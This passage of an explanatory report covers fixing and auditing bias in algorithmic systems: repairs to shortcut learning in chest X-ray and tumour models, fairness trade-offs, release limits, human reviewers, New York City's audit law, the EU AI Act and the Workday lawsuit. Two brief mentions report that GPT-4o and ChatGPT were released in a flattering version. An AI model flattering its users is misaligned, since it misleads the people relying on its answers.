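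Other methods that did not use group names sometimes made results worse. On records of heart patients, a model trained in the ordinary way was 93.3% accurate in the worst-served group. Two methods that give extra weight to cases a first model handled badly produced models that were only 67.2% and 52.7% accurate in that group.

### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a deep network turn an image into a list of features, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the last layer combines them into a score:

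score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

If the earlier layers have learned to detect both the tag and the shadow, only the last layer's weights w need correcting. Developers freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the two-weight scanner model, this would reduce the tag's weight from 2.94 to zero and leave the shadow's at 1.73.

The method is quick, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. With 10 X-rays in the smallest group, the set can have at most 40. The images should also be new to the network, because if it already classifies them all correctly, almost no error is left to learn from. And if the earlier layers never learned to detect the shadow, no choice of weights in the last layer will help.

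### Removing an attribute from the representation

A different approach changes the features themselves, so that they no longer reveal an attribute such as sex. According to *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), most such methods minimise a sum of two terms:

loss on the task + λ × (a measure of how much the features reveal the attribute),

where λ sets how much the second term matters. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the attribute from the features. The main network learns to diagnose the disease while making the second network fail.

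Projection, which Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models, removes a single direction from a trained model's features. To remove a shortcut this way, developers estimate its direction from cases with the same diagnosis, because otherwise it would also capture signs of the disease. They then move every case along that direction to the average position of cases without the shortcut. A gentler variant leaves the features alone and trains the model further, penalizing the square of the score's sensitivity to movement along that direction.

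### 3,456 models of chest X-rays

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such repairs last when a model moves to another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting a collapsed lung, and recognising X-rays with no abnormality. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race together. The training methods included ordinary training, resampling, group-robust training and two kinds of adversarial training.

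For each model, the researchers froze the features and trained a simple classifier to predict the attribute from them. They also measured the gap between groups in the more dangerous error, which was missing a disease or, in the "no abnormality" task, calling a sick patient healthy. Models whose features predicted the attribute better tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no abnormality" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations alone don't prove that encoding the attribute caused the gaps.

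The repairs worked well on held-out X-rays from Boston. In ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group-robust and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC, but other measures sometimes got worse. In the "no abnormality" task, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, and the correlation between the two was −0.85 for age.

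The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute they tended to be less fair, and in 3 more the positive relationship was weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for age in detecting fluid to −0.50 for sex and race together in detecting a collapsed lung.

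A gap between groups can also appear when a model is used in a new place. One model, trained on X-rays from California, labeled sick men and sick women there as healthy about equally often. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues therefore advise against choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. They recommend that a developer with no data from the new site first discard models whose AUC is more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model, then pick the one whose features reveal least about the attribute. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute, this led to smaller gaps on average than choosing by the gap at the original site. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ greatly overstates the certainty, because 42 results could not produce a value that small. It appears to come from treating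 1,000 resamples of those results as separate observations.

### What later studies changed

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) treats the failure to carry over as an established finding, and adds that removing demographic information does not guarantee fair behaviour. The explanation for the failure is less certain. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out that researchers have less direct evidence for the step from encoding an attribute to using it in a diagnosis.

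The most important change concerns the advice to prefer models that encode little. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, showed that removing an attribute completely can create a bias. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the rule must flag the same share s of each. A group in which a share p is sick will then have an error rate of at least |s − p|, so for two groups

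error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another. If the repaired rule must flag both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and one group may bear all of that error.

It is safer to make the features alike only among people with the same true outcome. This equalises error rates but allows selection rates to differ. Parikh and colleagues tried both approaches on seven tasks. The table gives results for two of the tasks, after the researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, to exaggerate the difference between groups. Each gap runs from 0 to 1, and the calibration gap compares how far each group's average prediction is from its actual rate.

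| Data and training | AUC | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, attribute removed for everyone | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census, removed within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fluid in the lungs, attribute removed for everyone | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
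| Fluid in the lungs, removed within each outcome | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the census data, removing the attribute for everyone turned a small gap in error rates into a large one. On the X-rays, it narrowed the gap, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results. But the removal was incomplete, since a separate classifier could still predict patients' sex from the features better than chance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also depended on incomplete removal. They agree that ordinary models encode more demographic information than their predictions require, and recommend reducing it to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate and fair.

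Equalising features across groups within each outcome is also more likely to keep working when the system moves to a new site. If only the share of sick people in each group changes, error rates stay equal across groups. This no longer holds if the disease looks different at the new site or the new scanner produces different images.

Other work has had mixed results. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that reducing the features' dependence on demographics improved fairness across combinations of groups in four tasks. All four tasks used the same collection of X-rays, so the results provide little evidence about other hospitals. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that this kind of repair has fundamental limits when the test cases come from the same source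 as the training cases. They argue that developers should first work out what kind of bias their data contain.

### Five repairs for the same shortcuts

An April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender compared repairs under conditions a small medical team might face. They used nine sets of images, each with a known shortcut. Eight sets had 1,000 images for development, with only 10 in the smallest group. The ninth, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut, which was size. Follicles at a later stage of growth are usually larger, but size is not a valid sign of the stage.

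The researchers trained one faulty network on each set and applied five repairs to it. Four of the repairs needed the shortcut labelled in each image, which the researchers had already done. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If only the watermark on a photograph has changed, for instance, the altered picture goes back into the training set with its original label. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups in six of the nine sets.

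| Images (shortcut) | No repair | Last layer | Group-robust | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiles (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours, set 1 (hospital's colours) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
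| Tumours, set 2 (hospital's colours) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Generated images did best in six of the nine sets. Group-robust training and projection gained less, but they were the only repairs that improved the average in all nine. Bender helped to develop the image-generation method, and the test conditions put two of the other methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had mostly memorised, and group-robust training normally starts from scratch instead of from a faulty network.

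The main practical obstacle was having to know the shortcut in advance. Delzer and Bender tried to replace the hand-made labels by grouping the network's heat maps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine sets. Even then, a person who knew what to look for usually had to draw the groups by hand. In one set of tumour images, the grouping picked out a black bar on a few slides but missed the hospital's colours. Generated images need no such labels, but they need a reliable teacher. The study used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher, which a team dealing with a real shortcut would seldom have. Without one, a human expert would have to judge thousands of pictures.

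Choosing between versions of a repair was also unreliable. In eight of the sets, the smallest group had only two validation images, so one image could change the average over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points. For the follicles, with labels from heat maps, the version of the sensitivity penalty that did best in validation scored 68.8% on the test images, which was worse than making no repair.

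### Why a repair can move the harm

A repair usually changes the scores of many people, including those the old rule classified correctly. In the reweighting example, switching from the tag to the shadow corrects 17 of the 20 errors but creates 147 new ones among the other 980 patients. The switch makes sense only if the hospital expects the link between scanner and disease to break.

An average can hide such a shift. In the second set of tumour images, the repair with generated images left average accuracy unchanged, but accuracy in the worst-served group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. A repair can also narrow the gap between groups in one kind of error and widen it in another. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a repair to a pneumonia model that had raised too many false alarms for women. Balanced sampling and adversarial training narrowed the gap in false alarms, but the share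 of pneumonia cases found improved more for men, so the gap in missed cases widened. In Amsterdam, the bias reversed direction between the first model and the pilot.

A repaired model may also fail when someone reuses it for a different task. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) reports that features repaired for one prediction task sometimes produced larger gaps in selection rates on another task than unrepaired features did.

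### Which checks to repeat

If a repair changes only the threshold, the scores stay the same, so the tester can keep the earlier results on ranking and calibration. The tester still has to measure selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates again for every group. Retraining produces a new model, so the tester has to repeat every check, including on groups that the repair did not target.

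A repaired rule should be tested on new cases, because a team that used a test set to find a fault and choose a repair has partly fitted the repair to chance features of that set. Suppose the team tries 20 repairs, each with a true accuracy of 70% on the worst-served group, and keeps the one that does best on 100 test cases from that group. If the repairs make independent errors, the chosen one will score about 78% on average, and the extra 8 points will be luck. A second set of cases that nobody has used to make any choice would give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

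*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* stresses that a repair that works on stored records, even those of another hospital, still needs testing on new patients. Such tests are rare. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that classifies ultrasound images of fetuses. Only 11 compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than 5 percentage points. None of the 78 set a limit for such gaps in advance or tested a repair on new patients.

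## Deciding whether to release the system

Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable, who may bear it, and what the alternative to the system is, because test results alone can't show whether a system is good enough to use. It is best to make these decisions before the tests, while nobody knows which limits the system would meet.

### Setting limits in advance

Take the hospital rule that flags patients for extra care. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are seriously ill, and the rule misses 30 of these and wrongly flags 80 others. Suppose the nurses who now choose patients miss 38 and wrongly flag 40. If missing a sick patient is k times as bad as a needless flag, the total harm is

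rule: 80 + 30k

nurses: 40 + 38k.

The rule does less harm only if k is above 5. With k = 10, the rule's total is 380 against 420, and with k = 3 it is 170 against 154. If the team chooses k after seeing these figures, anyone who wants to launch can pick a value that favours the rule.

The total also doesn't show who is harmed. In the earlier example, the rule missed 12 of the 20 seriously ill patients in a smaller group. If the nurses miss only 8, the rule misses four more people in that group even though it lowers the total. The team therefore needs separate limits, such as these invented ones.

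| Question | Limit |
|---|---|
| Is the total harm lower than under the nurses? | Yes, with k = 10 |
| Does the rule miss more sick patients in any group than the nurses do? | By no more than 5 percentage points |
| Do irrelevant details change decisions? | In fewer than 1% of paired tests |
| Does the rule work on live cases? | Miss rate in the silent trial within 3 points of the held-out test |

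A test should count as a pass only if the whole confidence interval lies within the limit. With 20 sick patients, a miss rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the test can't show whether the rule meets the 5-point limit. The team should treat such a result as unresolved and collect more cases before release.

A release decision has to cover more than error rates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits against preset criteria that cover governance, risk assessment and differences between groups. As part of governance, a named person whose success doesn't depend on launching on time should be able to stop a release. OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, while in Amsterdam a city official with the authority to end the welfare project did so.

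The same person should sign a list of what nobody tested. For the hospital rule, the list might include patients under 18, combinations of race and sex with too few cases to test, and a scanner due to arrive next year. Staff can then watch for those cases.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a rule makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

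p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 test cases without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases in a row. If it makes 100,000 decisions a year, that would mean 1,000 serious errors. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases when none have failed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

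The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in use. If a tester makes 300 résumés by putting ten names on each of 30 templates, and failures depend on the template, the test provides closer to 30 cases' worth of evidence, and the limit is about 10%. The limit is also about 10% for a group that supplies only 30 of the 300 cases. Finding no failures also tells the tester only about the kinds of failure the test counts. The health-risk software, for example, would have passed a test that counted errors in predicting cost.

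### Comparing the rule with human decisions

An imperfect rule may still be better than the people it would replace. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) make the best-known case for this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A recruiter may not know why she rejected an applicant, and she would notice if asked to judge the same applicant again under another name. An investigator can examine an algorithm's label, training data and inputs, and rerun a decision thousands of times with one detail changed. If the investigator finds a bias, developers can change the rule, which is usually easier than changing the habits of hundreds of managers.

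*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) supports the claim about accuracy. The researchers trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated its decisions. The model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. It could also have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so these estimates rely partly on differences between lenient and strict judges.

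However, the simulation assumed that judges would follow the model. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined what happened when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges drifted back towards their old habits.

The evidence in hiring is mixed. Gao and colleagues compare the racial gaps in fourteen language models with the 1.6-point gap in favour of white names that the field experiment found at 108 large companies. Of the ten models with a significant gap, two had a larger one than the companies: GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured white names, and Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured Black names. The comparison is rough because employers decided whether to call back real-looking applicants, while the models answered yes or no to a short profile.

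It also doesn't show who chooses better staff. Researchers often check a model by how well it agrees with human ratings, but Castleman and colleagues point out that those ratings may be biased or wrong. A fair comparison gives the rule and the staff the same cases and measures both against an outcome that neither controls. Amsterdam came closer to such a comparison when it tested its caseworkers as well as its model.

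The argument from inspection depends on access to the system. An applicant or a journalist usually can't rerun a vendor's software. Even the auditors that New York City requires aren't guaranteed access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

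### Uses that good results may not justify

Some critics argue that certain decisions should not be automated even if the system passes every test. One reason is scale. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) accepts that an employer who rejects people for arbitrary reasons doesn't necessarily wrong them, since they can apply elsewhere, but argues that they are wronged when many employers use the same arbitrary rule and it shuts them out everywhere. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) similarly argues that bias in a vendor's tool can reach every employer that uses it.

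The pymetrics data support only part of this argument. Repeated rejections were unusually common, but the software did not shut anyone out completely in the researchers' simulation. Using different models for different employers would reduce the problem without giving up automation.

Another reason not to release a system is that its use may be disproportionate. The Participation Council raised this objection to Amsterdam's screening of every welfare applicant, and a more accurate model would not resolve it. However, caseworkers had already been reading every application, so the objection also applies to the old process, unless profiling by software is more intrusive than reading a form.

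The third reason is the lack of consent, since people who need a job or welfare can't easily refuse the system that assesses them. New York City's rules require employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but not to provide one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. Consent is also missing when a human decides, but applicants can at least talk to a recruiter and correct a misunderstanding.

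The EU's AI Act bans certain systems regardless of their test results, including those that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and most systems that infer employees' emotions. For other systems, the comparison with human judgement matters much more when someone has to make the decision anyway, such as which sick patient to treat first, than when nobody needs to make it.

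### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Organisations often answer these worries by having a person approve each decision. Experiments suggest that this protects people less than one might expect.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. The résumés were of comparable quality and indicated race through names and memberships. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even when they thought the AI's quality was low. The participants were not hiring for their own firms, and real recruiters may take more care.

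Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some cases came with predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

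| Help given | Accuracy of diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

Clinicians did 11.3 points worse with the biased model and 2.9 points better with the standard one. If clinicians reacted the same way in practice, a model that was biased on more than about a fifth of its patients would do more harm than good (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). The explanations were meant to help clinicians notice a bad model, but the small improvement they brought could easily be due to chance.

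The way a system presents its output may affect whether its bias changes staff decisions. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, the participants' decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose to call the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. This was an online experiment with written summaries, so a team that uses flags instead of recommendations should still test them with its own staff.

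A reviewer can also make things worse by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a rule is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 40% of those, leaving 30 errors, but also reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 errors and brings the total to 68. To measure this before release, the team can give reviewers past cases with known answers, mix in some wrong recommendations, and count both kinds of change. As another safeguard, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, as in a pilot.

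### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper, employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

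The audit reports impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although older laws against discrimination still apply. The researchers collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

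Several gaps make the published ratios hard to trust. The law doesn't require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth, where the gap may be much larger. Auditors may pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide adverse impact, as it did with pymetrics. They may also use test data if there is too little real data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they would show little bias whatever the tool did.

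Missing data can also change the result. Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, and a tool selects 180 of 400 known Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be

(180/500)/0.5 = 0.72.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones. The worst case can't be true for every group at once, but the range is wide enough that many of the audits can't rule out adverse impact.

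Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the study's researchers suspect that employers withhold unfavourable audits, since lawyers may consider a fine less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

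Enforcement was weak in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

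The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools. The firm is only forecasting this, and better enforcement would not close the gaps in the audits themselves.

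### The EU AI Act

The EU's law is broader and classes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, among others, as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for possible biases and test the systems against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

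These duties are not yet in force. Most will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties remain the same and that those for hiring and similar uses are delayed by 16 months. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly provided more time.

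The Act sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups and doesn't specify a measure of fairness. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, providers assess their own compliance. The standards may supply some details, but a team that releases a system in 2026 has to set its own limits.

### The Workday case

Courts can also act under older discrimination law, usually after the harm has happened. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that use its software rejected him more than 100 times. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal law, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because the company is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't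 Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

No court has decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminated, and the current dispute is over who can sue together. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider classes. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that two different companies built the challenged features, which each customer configures for itself. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

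If settings and results differ between employers as much as Workday argues, an audit of the vendor's pooled data can't show that any one employer's use is fair. Employers still face legal risk. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators consider existing discrimination law fully applicable to automated decisions.

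### Monitoring and withdrawal

A system that met every limit at release can stop meeting them when the applicants, the equipment or the model changes. A yearly audit is too slow to catch these changes, since a vendor can replace a model overnight. The team should decide in advance what to watch and how to respond.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs go missing or arrive in a new format | Stop using the output until someone has fixed the cause |
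| The vendor or the team changes the model | Repeat the tests before the new version goes live |
| The share of people flagged leaves its expected range | Investigate, and pause if nobody finds the cause by a set date |
| A group's error rate exceeds the release limit | Withdraw the system |
| Staff almost never overrule the system | Test the reviewers with known errors |

The expected range depends on the number of cases. If a system normally flags 15% of 10,000 applicants a month, chance alone will rarely move that rate by more than about 1 percentage point (three standard deviations). For a group of 500 applicants, the range is almost 5 points either way, so the system can treat a small group badly for months before the monthly figures show it. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one, which is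 acceptable if an alarm only prompts an investigation but too high if it automatically withdraws the system.

Error rates are harder to track than how often the system flags cases, because its decisions affect which outcomes get recorded. Experts therefore need to check a random sample of the cases it did not flag. If they check 300 and find no misses, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share of unflagged cases that should have been flagged. Complaints and appeals can reveal problems sooner, as users' reports did with ChatGPT's flattery, but people who were never offered a programme seldom complain about it.

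An organisation can realistically withdraw a system only if something can take its place. A welfare office that has dismissed its caseworkers will be tempted to keep a faulty model running, so offices should keep enough trained staff to resume the old process and should rehearse the switch. Under the EU Act, organisations that have reason to believe a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and inform the provider. Switching the system off doesn't undo its past decisions, so the team also needs stored inputs, scores and model versions to find the people the faulty rule turned down and decide their cases again.
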